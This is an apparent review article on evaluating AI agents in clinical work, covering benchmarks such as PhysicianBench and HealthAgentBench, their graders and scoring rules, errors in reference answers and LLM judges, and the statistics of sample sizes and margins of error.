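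To protect privacy, the team shifted dates, altered test values slightly and had a language model rewrite the notes. They also deleted some diagnoses and drugs at random and inserted irrelevant ones. Physicians reviewed every task before release. Nine of the agent's 14 tools search the record, four create prescriptions, other orders, appointments and messages, and one saves a file. Each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the server, so orders from one attempt can't affect the next.

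The tasks contain 670 separately graded steps, called checkpoints, each of which tests data retrieval, clinical reasoning, action or documentation. Three kinds of grader mark them. A code grader searches the server for an order of the right kind created during the attempt. A hybrid grader calculates the correct value from the record, uses a language model to find the corresponding value in the agent's text, and compares the two. An LLM judge grades reasoning and notes as pass, partial or fail, using a list of what a good answer contains.

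### One task from instruction to grade

In one task, the agent plays a hormone specialist. A 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, whose adrenal glands make too little cortisol, has sent a message about fatigue, poor appetite, a fast heartbeat and unstable blood pressure. She takes 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day to replace the cortisol. The agent has to find the cause of her disease, judge whether the dose is adequate, and save a plan that covers doses, tests, referrals and what to do if she doesn't improve.

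Treatment depends on the cause. In primary adrenal insufficiency, the adrenal glands are damaged and usually also stop making aldosterone, a hormone that keeps salt in the body, so patients often need a second drug, fludrocortisone, to replace it. In the secondary form, the glands lack the signal from the pituitary but still make aldosterone. This woman has the secondary form, caused by long use of steroid eye drops and opioids.

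Claude Opus 4.6 began sensibly by searching for her diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and vital signs. It found the eye drops, a heart rate of 105 to 127 and blood pressure readings up to 164/86. The recorded diagnosis was "adrenal insufficiency, unspecified", so the model had to infer the type. It concluded that she had the primary form because her level of renin, a hormone that often rises in that form, was high. Her aldosterone result, which was not low, should have made it doubt this. It then recommended fludrocortisone, which can raise blood pressure further. It also wrote that she needed an urgent cardiology referral but never created one.

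The *PhysicianBench* website lists the task's six checkpoints and reports that the model passed two. The results in the last column are inferred from the paper's description of failures of all four types.

| Checkpoint | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve her history, doses, hormone results and vital signs | Hybrid | Failed: found the recorded diagnosis but left it out |
| Judge the current dose and identify the type of disease | LLM judge | Failed: chose the primary form |
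| Propose new morning and evening doses | LLM judge | Passed |
| Refer her to cardiology | Code | Failed: no referral in the record |
| Plan for a lack of improvement | LLM judge | Passed |
| Write a complete plan without unsafe advice | LLM judge | Failed: recommended fludrocortisone |

A grader that read only the plan would have found a referral, but in a hospital the woman would have had no appointment unless someone noticed that the order was missing. However, the instruction already includes some of the reasoning expected of a specialist, because it says to consider both forms of the disease and gives the usual dose range. The task therefore tests a model's ability to carry out the listed steps more than its ability to think of them.

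### One attempt and three attempts

Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues ran 12 models three times on every task. The table shows six of the models. Its fourth column is calculated from other numbers in the paper.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Success on all three | Success on at least one of three | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% | 62% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% | 47% | 25.2 |
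| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% | 43% | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% | 43% | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% | 33% | 35.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 5.3% | 1% | 13% | 16.7 |

The paper reports a 57.4% chance that GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once in three attempts. This can't be the share of tasks it completed at least once, because with 100 tasks that would be a whole number. The figure matches an estimate that treats each task's success rate over three runs as its true rate. The published figures imply that GPT-5.5 completed 28 tasks in all three attempts, 21 in two, 13 in one and 38 in none.

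If GPT-5.5 had a 46% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all three attempts on about 10% of the tasks and failed all three on about 15%. It actually succeeded every time on 28% and failed every time on 38%, so some tasks are reliably within its ability and others reliably beyond it. Chance decided the outcome mainly in the remaining third. A hospital would care most about the 28%, because a second attempt helps only if somebody notices that the first one failed.

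No physician's score is available for comparison, but a specialist working under the same rules would probably fail some tasks too, for instance by leaving one expected item out of a note.

### The arithmetic of chained steps

An attempt succeeds only if the agent passes every checkpoint, just as a LiveClin case requires every answer to be right. With *n* independent checkpoints, each passed with probability *p*, the chance of success is

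*p*ⁿ

PhysicianBench averages 6.7 checkpoints per task, so a success rate of 46.3% corresponds to a probability of passing each checkpoint of *p* = 0.463^(1/6.7), or about 89%. At that rate, the agent would complete 56% of the shortest tasks, which have five checkpoints, and 35% of the longest, which have nine. To complete 90% of tasks of average length, it would have to pass more than 98% of its checkpoints.

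By the same formula, an agent that succeeds at 70% of single steps, as the best early model did on MedAgentBench, would complete about 9% of tasks with 6.7 such steps.

Checkpoints are not independent. In the adrenal task, mistaking the type of disease also led to the unsafe advice in the final plan. When errors cluster like this, they spoil fewer tasks, so an agent can complete 46% of tasks with a lower pass rate on individual checkpoints. That pass rate could be anywhere from 46%, if every failed attempt failed every checkpoint, to about 92%, if every failed attempt missed exactly one. The 89% estimate is close to the upper limit, and the true rate is probably lower.

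A later test of the same tasks, *MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026), shows that success on whole tasks can depend heavily on how errors are distributed. GPT-5.5 completed 80% of the subtasks on average and Claude Sonnet 5 completed 78%. If errors were independent, these averages would give similar whole-task success rates of 23% and 19% on one attempt. But on the paper's measure of whole tasks over three runs, GPT-5.5 scored 38% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 17%, apparently because Claude Sonnet 5 spread its errors over more tasks.

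Tang and Wang define that measure as the estimated chance of at least one success in three attempts. But their results on the 100 tasks are all whole percentages, which their formula would rarely produce, so it is unclear exactly what they counted. Their figures should not be compared directly with those in the original paper.

### Where the agents fail

On average, 50% of the failed checkpoints in PhysicianBench were about clinical reasoning, 19% about actions, 18% about documentation and 12% about data retrieval. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the main bottleneck. But these are shares of all failures, so they depend partly on how many checkpoints of each type there are. Half of the checkpoints in the adrenal task test reasoning. If that is typical, reasoning would account for half of the failures even if models failed every type of checkpoint at the same rate.

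In the detailed comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the models rarely reached a wrong conclusion. More often, they left out something the graders expected, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. In most failed actions, as with the missing cardiology referral, the model wrote the right step in its note but placed no order in the record. GPT-5.5 made fewer errors of every kind, and it searched the record more thoroughly on the tasks where it did better. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes contradicted the record, for example by writing that a patient wasn't taking a type of stomach drug that was on the medication list.

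An omission can be as dangerous as a wrong diagnosis, or it can hardly matter. The pass rule treats both cases alike, so a 54% failure rate doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 would have harmed 54% of the patients.

The software around the model also affects its score. Tang and Wang built MedHarness, a system that tracks an agent's progress, checks whether its orders went through and helps it recover from errors. On all 100 tasks, it raised GPT-5.5's score on their whole-task measure from 38% to 45% and Kimi K2.7 Code's from 2% to 15%. In a sample of 20 tasks, GPT-5.5's score rose from 31% to 72%. This much larger gain is a reason to distrust results from so few tasks.

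Results for newer models come from other benchmarks. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), an agent must make the right diagnosis, complete the required clinical actions and ask all the essential questions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were still much better at diagnosis than at doing everything the case required. Claude Opus 5.5 got the diagnosis right in 90.7% of 333 tasks but scored 49.8% on the actions, and it met all three conditions in 28.8% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4%, 39.3% and 24.3% on the same measures.

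Doctors use record systems through a screen rather than through FHIR requests, which are meant for software. *MedUIGym* (2026) tests agents that read screenshots of a simulated hospital record and control it with a mouse and keyboard. It has 15,739 tasks. The 12 models tested had difficulty with tasks that combined reading the chart, deciding on treatment and writing notes. More reasoning helped on some tasks, but not consistently.

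### Microsoft's benchmark of records, scans and slides

*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research project, tests agents on a wider range of work. The current version has 75 tasks in nine categories. The agent types commands and writes programs in a terminal instead of using a hospital's record interface. It might correct a faulty X-ray report, mark the tumour on a microscope image too large to view in one piece, or find errors that the researchers planted in a database of more than 800,000 rows. No task requires it to prescribe drugs or order tests.

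Scoring is again all or nothing, so in a CT task, for example, the agent must label every abnormality correctly to pass. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 50.7% each, and Claude Opus 5 completed 32.0%. Results differed widely between categories. Claude Opus 5.5 passed nine of the ten tasks on finding tumour areas and all six on answering questions from a hospital database. No agent passed more than three of the ten CT tasks or two of the ten MRI tasks.

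Long tasks can cause errors of their own, but the arithmetic above assumes that a step is no harder in a long task than on its own. Liu, Zhang and colleagues asked the 51 database questions in five separate tasks and again in one combined task. Claude Opus 5 answered 48 correctly in the separate tasks but only 27 in the combined one, where it skipped 24 of the calculations and filled in the most common answers from the training examples. Better organisation can prevent such errors. Claude Opus 5.5 divided the combined task among four helper agents and answered all 51 questions correctly in both versions.

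The benchmark's first version, from June 2026, had 54 tasks in seven categories, and the best agent completed about 42% of them, according to Sina's *微软研究院打造的医疗AI"考场"* (2026), a Chinese news report. The rise to 57.3% reflects changes to the set of tasks as well as newer models.

### Patients who don't respond to treatment

PhysicianBench records the agent's orders but doesn't simulate their effects on the patient. If the agent prescribes fludrocortisone, the server stores the prescription, but the woman's blood pressure stays the same. Blood tests that the agent orders never return results. The agent can't notice that a drug is doing harm and stop it, so the graders have to judge the order from the record and the note alone.

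Delay doesn't affect the grade either. If the woman with the blocked bowel artery were a case in such a benchmark, an agent that read 40 old notes before ordering the angiogram could get the same grade as one that ordered it at once, although part of her bowel might die in the meantime.

*Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026), a study from the Wharton School and WHU, connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to Body Interact, a commercial simulator used to train medical students. Test results take time to arrive, and the virtual patient can get worse while the model works out its next step. The model received screenshots, stethoscope sounds and video of scans. It treated four patients 60 times each. One was at home with low blood sugar, and three were in an emergency department, one each with pneumonia, a stroke and heart failure.

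The agent successfully treated the patient with low blood sugar in all 60 runs, taking 177 seconds on average. Students succeeded in 94.9% of runs and took 285 seconds, while an emergency physician succeeded in 263 seconds. The pneumonia case is harder because the user must order and interpret blood tests and a chest X-ray, give antibiotics, oxygen and fluids, and hand the patient over to a lung specialist. If this takes too long, the patient's oxygen and blood pressure can fall dangerously. Students completed this case in 78% of runs and the heart failure case in only 52%.

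Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, reports that the agent matched or exceeded the students' completion rates across the cases and was much faster. It talked to patients less than the humans did and ordered more tests than the physician. The agent's stated confidence predicted fairly well whether its diagnosis was right.

The comparison with students has weaknesses, despite the total of 14,691 student runs. Nearly four fifths of these runs were of the stroke case, and only 78 were of the low blood sugar case. Meincke and colleagues had no information about the students' training, and some users may have changed the time limit. The agent could also work faster because it could name a button and have software press it, while students had to find the button on the screen. The comparison with experts relies on one physician.

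The simulator can show the consequences of a decision only because its patients are artificial. Its designers decided how each patient responds to treatment, and a real patient might respond differently. Some of the cases are also straightforward. The woman with low blood sugar says that she is diabetic and asks for her glucose to be checked, and the user picks the diagnosis from four options. Giving sugar and calling the emergency services is enough to complete her case. There is no long record to search, unlike in PhysicianBench. The sixty runs per case show how consistently the agent handles the same four patients, but they don't show how it would do with others.

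According to Nature Asia, Jakob Kather and colleagues developed MIRA, an agent that works in an isolated record system, and evaluated it on data from more than 500 real emergency cases. The Next Web points out that the patients were simulated, the notes were clean and text-only, and there were no physical examinations.

*A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation* proposes combining two simulations, which the agent would act on through a realistic record interface. One would simulate how a disease progresses and responds to the agent's orders, and the other would track beds, staff and equipment. A late scan could then harm the patient, and too many tests for one patient could delay another's care. To make simulated patients respond realistically, the designers would need to know what happens to patients under treatments their doctors didn't choose, which an individual hospital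 record can't show.

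## Where the reference answers come from

A benchmark score measures agreement with a set of reference answers, so errors in those answers become errors in the score. Medical benchmarks take their answers from four sources: the key to an exam question, the decision that the patient's own doctors recorded, the judgement of a panel of physicians, or the verdict of an LLM judge. Suppose a benchmark asks what should happen to the woman with abdominal pain after her first examination. The four sources could treat her like this:

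| Source | Reference answer for this patient | What agreement with it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Exam key | An urgent scan, because the question writer gave her a clot | Whether a model reaches the conclusion that the writer built into the case |
| Hospital record | Home, because her doctor suspected gastroenteritis | Whether a model does what her doctors did |
| Panel | An urgent scan, by three votes to two | Whether a model shares the commonest opinion among the doctors asked |
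| LLM judge | None fixed; a second model grades the reply, often against written criteria | Whether the reply satisfies the judging model |

A model that recommends the scan is right by the key and the panel but wrong by the record.

### Errors in exam keys

At exam boards, several people work on each question. At ABIM, for example, a writing task force, mentors and an approval committee all work on each specialist exam, according to Alwakeel and colleagues. Boards can also look at how candidates answered a new question and drop it if the strongest candidates did badly. MedQA, whose questions come mostly from study websites, has no documented checks of this kind. Alwakeel and colleagues report that the paper introducing it included a sample question with a medically wrong answer, which the dataset's creators didn't notice.

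Google's *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) reports a physician audit of the whole MedQA test set. At least three American physicians answered each of the 1,273 questions and then checked the answer key. The researchers repeatedly drew committees of three from these physicians and counted a fault only when all three reported it. They found that 3.8% of the questions lacked necessary information, 2.9% probably had the wrong answer in the key, and 0.7% had more than one correct answer, about 94 questions in total. When only a majority had to agree, they discarded up to 20.9% of the test set, so the estimate depends heavily on how many physicians must agree.

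When a question lacks necessary information, the missing piece is often an image. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) describes a MedQA question about a man with a rare skin disease, where the diagnosis depends on a photograph that the text version leaves out. Physicians who reviewed samples for *Medmarks* found one question that relies on a missing ECG and another that refers to a summary "above" that isn't there.

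These faults limit how high a model can score by answering correctly. If the physicians were right about the 2.9%, a model that always gave the medically correct answer would score about 97% at most, and less if it guessed wrongly where information was missing. The leading models on the Vals AI leaderboard, at about 96.5%, are already close to that limit. A model could reach the 99% that the MedHELM paper cites only by repeating some of the key's mistakes, perhaps because it had memorised them, unless the physicians were wrong about some of these questions.

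A newer audit started with the 107 questions, out of 3,076, on which none of the 12 models tested by Nananukul and Kejriwal matched the key. On 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same answer. One of the 107, from PubMedQA, asks whether the Barthel index, a score of everyday independence, is enough by itself to measure how stroke patients fare. The key gives "yes", and all 12 models answered "no". Another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, reviewed the 107 questions. It judged the key wrong for 18 and outdated for one, found a defensible alternative answer for 22, and considered 24 ambiguous. It found no fault with 60 questions that all 12 models had answered correctly.

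No clinician has confirmed these verdicts, and the auditing model may make the same mistakes as the models whose answers it reviewed. Claude flagged another 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, but removing all 125 flagged questions did not change the ranking of the 12 models. Only 12 of the 107 questions came from MedQA, while 48 came from MedMCQA and 42 from PubMedQA.

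Doctors can't always tell whether an answer key is wrong. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), two practising clinicians answered 319 MedQA questions, most of which GPT-4 had got wrong. They could look things up and spent a median of 29 minutes per question. When both disagreed with the key, the key may have been wrong, the question may have been too hard for both of them, or British practice, in which they had trained, may have differed from the American practice that MedQA assumes. Correct answers can also change over time.

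### What the treating doctors recorded

A recorded decision comes from a doctor who was responsible for the patient and could examine her. But doctors and coders make these entries to treat patients and bill for the treatment, so a benchmark's reference answers reflect those purposes when they are taken from the entries.

Mehandru and colleagues score models' final diagnoses in ER-Reason against billing codes. Under the official American coding guidelines, when a patient goes home from the emergency department, coders must enter the symptom rather than a diagnosis the doctor calls "probable" or "suspected". If the hospital admits the patient and the diagnosis is still probable at discharge, they code it as if it were certain. Two patients with suspected gastroenteritis, one sent home and one admitted, could therefore have "abdominal pain" and "gastroenteritis" as their reference answers,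 and a model that gave both the same diagnosis would be marked wrong on one of them.

Disposition depends on the hospital as well as the patient. A doctor may keep someone in the emergency department overnight because no ward bed is free, or admit a man with mild pneumonia because nobody at home can look after him. On a short-staffed night, she might send home a patient she would otherwise have watched for a few hours. The notes a model receives may not include these reasons. Some of ER-Reason's recorded dispositions aren't medical decisions, because the possible answers include leaving against medical advice, leaving before seeing a doctor, and walking out during the visit.

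The doctors may also have been wrong. Suppose they sent the woman home with suspected gastroenteritis and she came back the next day with part of her bowel dead. A benchmark that takes its reference answer from the first visit would count sending her home as correct and admitting her as wrong. If doctors are usually right, this affects a minority of cases, but a second opinion would help most in those cases. Researchers could look for patients who soon returned and correct their labels. They couldn't identify unnecessary admissions the same way, because when an admitted patient recovers, the record doesn't show whether she would have recovered at home.

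Extracting an answer from the record can add further errors. *ClinicalBench* (2026) is a set of questions about patients' successive hospital stays, as recorded in the MIMIC-IV database. A physician checked 241 automatically extracted reference answers and rated 44% fully correct and 29.5% outright wrong. None of the answers about changes in treatment was fully correct, because the software confused drugs given in hospital with drugs prescribed at discharge. It also tended to treat "history of" a disease as meaning that the disease was over. Faulty reference answers accounted for 63% of the cases in which the automatic scoring wrongly rejected a model's answer. These ratings come from a single reviewer, and they don't show how common errors are in ClinEnv's automatic labels, which come from the same database by a different method.

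### Panels of physicians

A panel can judge what the doctors should have done, which a record can't show. But its members often disagree, so the benchmark's designers have to decide how to turn several opinions into one answer.

In ER-Reason, two physicians score each finding and a third settles their disagreements, a process called adjudication. The first two gave exactly the same score 52.6% of the time, so the third decided the other 47.4%. If the third always sided with one of them, the first two would match the final answers about 76% of the time on average (52.6% plus half of 47.4%). An equally good physician who hadn't helped set the answers would probably match them less often, so 100% is not a fair standard for a model's score.

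Exact agreement is a strict measure because it counts ratings of +1 and +2 as just as much a disagreement as −2 and +2. The two physicians agreed more closely on the final ranking of the diagnoses. Mehandru and colleagues compare their figures with those of Brodeur and colleagues (2026), who tested OpenAI's o1 against physicians. In that study, two physicians scoring differential diagnoses for real emergency cases agreed exactly 54% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. Neither figure separates real clinical uncertainty from inconsistent rating. Asking each physician to rate some of the same cases again a few weeks later would help distinguish the two.

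Medical educators usually advise having at least ten experts on the panel for a script concordance test. Suppose that 60% of all specialists would rate a finding +1 and 40% would rate it +2. In a randomly drawn panel of three, +2 would win the majority 35% of the time. With 15 members, this falls to 21%. Partial credit also requires a large panel, because when a panel has two members and they disagree, each answer gets one vote and earns the full point. Mehandru and colleagues acknowledge that the traditional method needs a large panel, but say they used three physicians because the work requires specialists and takes a lot of their time.

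The largest body of data on physicians' disagreement comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria for a good reply. Physicians judged whether replies met particular criteria, such as telling the user to seek emergency care. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Most cases had two judges, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Much of their agreement could be due to chance, because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two people who answered at random with that frequency would disagree only 35% of the time. By this rough calculation, kappa is about 0.4.

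Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, so replacing a few unusually strict or lenient ones would hardly reduce disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while questions on which medicine is uncertain showed no such effect. Adding the missing facts would therefore make the labels somewhat more consistent, but it would also make a realistic conversation more like an exam vignette.

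PhysicianBench uses physicians as reviewers of a proposed answer. For each consultation, Liu and colleagues prepare instructions, a reference solution and grading rules. Eleven physicians took part in the review, which has three stages:

1. A physician goes through a checklist that asks whether the instructions are clear, the medicine is sound, the checkpoints are fair and the facts match the record.
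2. A language model turns the physician's comments into specific edits and gives a reason for each.
3. Physicians see the text before and after each edit and approve or reject it. Rejected edits go back to the second stage until the physicians have approved everything.

This process is good at finding unclear instructions and factual slips. But the reviewers start from somebody else's solution and may accept a reasonable plan they wouldn't have chosen themselves, so their approval doesn't show how many other specialists would have written the same plan. To find out, Liu and colleagues could ask specialists to solve some of the tasks without seeing the reference solution.

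### Language models as judges

Physicians can't read every free-text answer from every new model, so many benchmarks use an LLM judge. Its reliability depends heavily on the task. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test without answer options, the judge only had to decide whether a short answer meant the same as the reference answer, which averaged 3.4 words. A veterinarian agreed with 49 of 50 sampled verdicts, and a physician wasn't needed for comparisons such as "CRISPR-Cas9" with "CRISPR".

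HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to judge whether a long reply meets a criterion, which is a harder task. The usual measure of GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians is macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. It scored 0.709. Borgohain and Mariathas report that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between GPT-4.1 and physicians and among physicians.

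*MeditronFO* (2026) reports that a newer judge, Gemma-4-31B, agreed with individual physicians slightly better than they agreed with one another (0.698 versus 0.672 on the same measure). This doesn't make it a better judge of medicine, because a judge can score higher than individual physicians on this measure by always giving the majority's verdict. Suppose that 70% of physicians would mark a criterion as met. Two physicians picked at random would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a judge that gives the majority's verdict would agree with a random physician 70% of the time.

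Two judges that agree with physicians about equally well can still produce different scores. When the *MeditronFO* team replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemma as the judge, gpt-oss-120b's score rose by 6.9 points on the full HealthBench and 11.6 on the hard subset, but fell by 6.4 on the subset whose criteria several physicians had agreed on. No single correction can convert one judge's scores into the other's, so only scores from the same judge are comparable.

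Judges do much worse when they have to notice for themselves what a reply has left out. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to separate complete replies to patients' questions from incomplete ones. The judges' AUC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen complete reply above a randomly chosen incomplete one, was between 0.49 and 0.66. Guessing gives 0.5. To catch 90% of the incomplete replies, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the replies.

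Even when a judge and a clinician both rated a reply incomplete, their reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of cases. In one example, the clinician's reason was that the reply didn't warn about weights that could fall on a pregnant woman's abdomen, while the judge's was that it didn't mention conditions that make exercise unsafe, such as pre-eclampsia. For the HealthBench part of the study, GPT-4.1 produced the "clinician" labels by applying the physicians' criteria, so those results partly compare one model with another. The results are more reliable for a set of 540 replies that clinicians assessed directly, on which no judge scored above 0.56.

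The contrast with HealthBench's own figures suggests that much of its judge's reliability comes from the physicians' written criteria. PhysicianBench's judge also has a list of what a good answer contains, which should make it more reliable than a judge with only a general instruction. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, more detailed general scales did not help the judges tell good replies from bad ones and only made them call more replies incomplete.

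Model judges can also favour some models over others. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, GPT-4o ranked a set of answers that included its own, and its ratings differed significantly from those of four medical professionals. The paper suggests that GPT-4o may have recognised its own answers. Some judges also rarely express uncertainty. A clinician checking discharge summaries for *CareTransition-Audit* (2026) marked 38 items "unclear". Gemini 3 Flash answered yes to 20 of them and no to 17, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered no to 20. Each model used "unclear" no more than twice.

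Agreement between a model grader and clinicians can be better on a narrow task. In *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors*, a Mistral model rated how closely treatment advice matched the decisions of a hospital's tumour team. Its ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.647 with the median rating of five clinical experts.

### Different graders, different winners

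Which model ranks best can depend on who grades the answers. Beijing Daily reported in *首次大模型医学诊断能力测评在京完成* (2026) that Beijing Friendship Hospital and its partners tested five models on real cases from seven departments. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Qwen-Max, DeepSeek-R1 and o1, all old by the time the results came out in July 2026. More than 400 doctors scored the answers without knowing which model had written them. AI graders also scored the answers, and they ranked a different model first than the doctors did.

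Li Jian, a radiologist on the research team, said the difference arose because the AI graders recognise only standard answers, whereas real cases often have several acceptable ones. When a patient has chest pain, the sensible first response varies by department. A heart specialist considers coronary disease, a lung specialist considers a clot in the lung, and an emergency doctor immediately orders an ECG to look for a heart attack.

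That explanation is plausible, but the result doesn't establish it. The newspaper doesn't name the winners or give the scores, so the top two models may have scored almost the same. The AI graders may also have favoured a certain style of writing. The doctors' scores differed by seniority and region, so a different mix of doctors might have chosen another winner.

Two human experts can disagree in the same way. In *Large Language Models in Perioperative Antithrombotic Management*, two evaluators judged whether four models' advice on blood-thinning drugs around surgery was usable in practice. The first approved 52% of Claude's answers and 46% of DeepSeek's, while the second approved 54% of Claude's and 59% of DeepSeek's. Both rated ChatGPT lowest by a wide margin. The difference between Claude and DeepSeek was not statistically significant for either evaluator, so they probably chose different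 winners more because the two models were closely matched than because they disagreed deeply about medicine.

### How wrong labels blur a comparison

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to admit a patient, and suppose that a share *e* of the reference answers is wrong at random. A model with true accuracy *a* gets credit when it is right and the label is right, or when both are wrong. Its measured accuracy is

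*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If 20% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77%, and one that is right 85% of the time scores 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 71%. These errors shrink the gap between the two models from ten points to six, and a perfect model would score only 80%.

A smaller gap takes more cases to detect. When two models answer the same yes-or-no question differently, exactly one of them matches the label, even if the label is wrong. Wrong labels therefore change which model is marked correct, but not how often the models differ. The number of cases needed then grows roughly with the square of the factor by which the gap shrinks, here (10/6)², or nearly three times as many. The table assumes that both models answer the same cases. If each model answered a separate sample of patients, it would take about six times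 as many.

| Wrong labels | Better model scores | Weaker model scores | Cases needed, compared with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 92.3% | 82.9% | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 86% | 78% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 77% | 71% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 68% | 64% | 6.3 times |

An error rate like MedQA's hardly matters when two models are ten points apart, but it matters much more at the top of the leaderboard, where models score within half a point of each other and the wrong answers in the answer key outnumber the questions that separate them.

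More cases help researchers rank models correctly only if the errors in the labels are random. Suppose the labels are wrong for 20% of patients because a hospital's doctors tend to send a certain kind of patient home too soon. A model that has learned the same habit might be wrong about 15% of patients, all among those 20%. It would match the label for the 80% of patients whose labels are right and for the 15% where it repeats the doctors' mistake, so it would score 95% although its true accuracy is 85%. A better model, which is right about 95% of patients and whose errors are unrelated to the doctors' habit, would score 77%. A larger sample from the same hospital would make researchers more confident in the wrong ranking.

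### Scoring several acceptable answers

Some answers differ from the reference answer without either being wrong. A benchmark can allow for this by listing every acceptable answer, such as both observation and admission for a patient with unexplained chest pain. But this makes guessing more successful. If two of three possible dispositions are acceptable, a random choice is right two thirds of the time. Whoever writes the list also has to finish it before seeing the models' answers, or they may add an answer because a model argued for it persuasively.

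Written criteria suit longer answers, because two different treatment plans can both meet them. *ClinConsensus* (2026) has 30 physician-written criteria for each of its 2,500 cases and gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than ten, so a model can't collect points for a few obvious remarks. But a reply that meets 25 criteria can still score well without the step that would have saved the patient, unless that criterion counts for more than the others. A model can also meet more criteria by writing more. HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases based on clinicians' queries, adjusts its scores for length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

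Sometimes the correct answer is that the question can't be answered. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) audited a test of medical calculations and found suspect reference answers in 40 of its 55 kinds of question. Some questions had no answer because the patient's note lacked a necessary value. The paper proposes keeping these questions and changing their reference answer to "not available", so that a model gets credit for not making up a number.

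When several doctors have judged each case, researchers can also keep their answers separate instead of declaring one correct. They measure each doctor's agreement with the others and the model's agreement with the same doctors, then report both figures, as OpenAI did in its test of HealthBench judges. The doctors' figure shows what level of agreement is realistic. A hospital record usually contains only one final decision per visit, so a benchmark built from records can't use this method until other doctors have reviewed the cases.

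## How many cases a benchmark needs and what they cost

Having several doctors judge each case improves the reference answers but limits how many cases a team can afford. A score based on few cases is uncertain because another sample of patients could easily have produced a different score.

### Margins of error

Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent cases right, the interval extends about this far on either side of the score:

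1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

About 95% of the 95% confidence intervals calculated from repeated samples of the same size would contain the model's score on an unlimited supply of similar cases. GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of PhysicianBench's 100 tasks, so its margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.463 × 0.537/100), or 9.8 percentage points.

| Result | Cases | Score | Margin in points | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
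| GPT-5.5, PhysicianBench tasks | 100 | 46.3% | 9.8 | 37% to 56% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, ER-Reason stepwise cases | 194 | 70.1% | 6.4 | 64% to 77% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, ER-Reason exact diagnosis codes | 3,984 | 39.9% | 1.5 | 38% to 41% |

Mehandru and colleagues report almost the same intervals for the two ER-Reason results. Halving a margin of error takes four times as many cases. PhysicianBench would need about 1,060 tasks to reduce GPT-5.5's margin to 3 percentage points, and about 9,600 to reduce it to 1.

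Liu and colleagues report GPT-5.5's score on PhysicianBench as 46.3 ± 1.2, but the 1.2 seems to be only the spread between three runs on the same 100 tasks. Runs with 45, 47 and 47 successes, for example, would have a standard deviation of 1.2. This spread shows how much the model's score varies between runs, but not how it would do on another 100 consultations. Given how often GPT-5.5 succeeded on each task, averaging three runs reduces the margin of error from 9.8 to about 8 points, and even an unlimited number of runs would leave it at about 7.

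Two models tested on the same tasks can be compared more precisely than their separate confidence intervals suggest, because the easy and hard cases are the same for both. GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 14.6 points. Liu and colleagues mention eight tasks on which Claude did better. If GPT-5.5 did better on about 23, the margin of error on its lead is about 10 points, compared with 13 if each model had taken a separate set of tasks. The lead is therefore probably real. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 are within 4 points of one another, which is too close to rank them.

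Scores for single specialties are much less certain. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 leads in every specialty group except kidney and urinary disease, where the best Claude models scored 33.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 29.2%. These percentages imply eight tasks with three attempts each, so the difference is one successful attempt out of 24.

Many medical tests of language models use even fewer cases. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* used 30 vignettes, which left the intervals too wide to rank the models precisely. With 30 cases, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way.

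### Several questions about one patient

The formula assumes that cases are independent, but errors about the same patient tend to cluster, as they did in PhysicianBench's adrenal task. A benchmark may therefore count four errors that all come from one mistake.

Survey statisticians correct for this by estimating how many independent questions would carry the same information. With *N* questions, *m* for each case, and a correlation of *ρ* between the results on two questions from the same case, the effective number is

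*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

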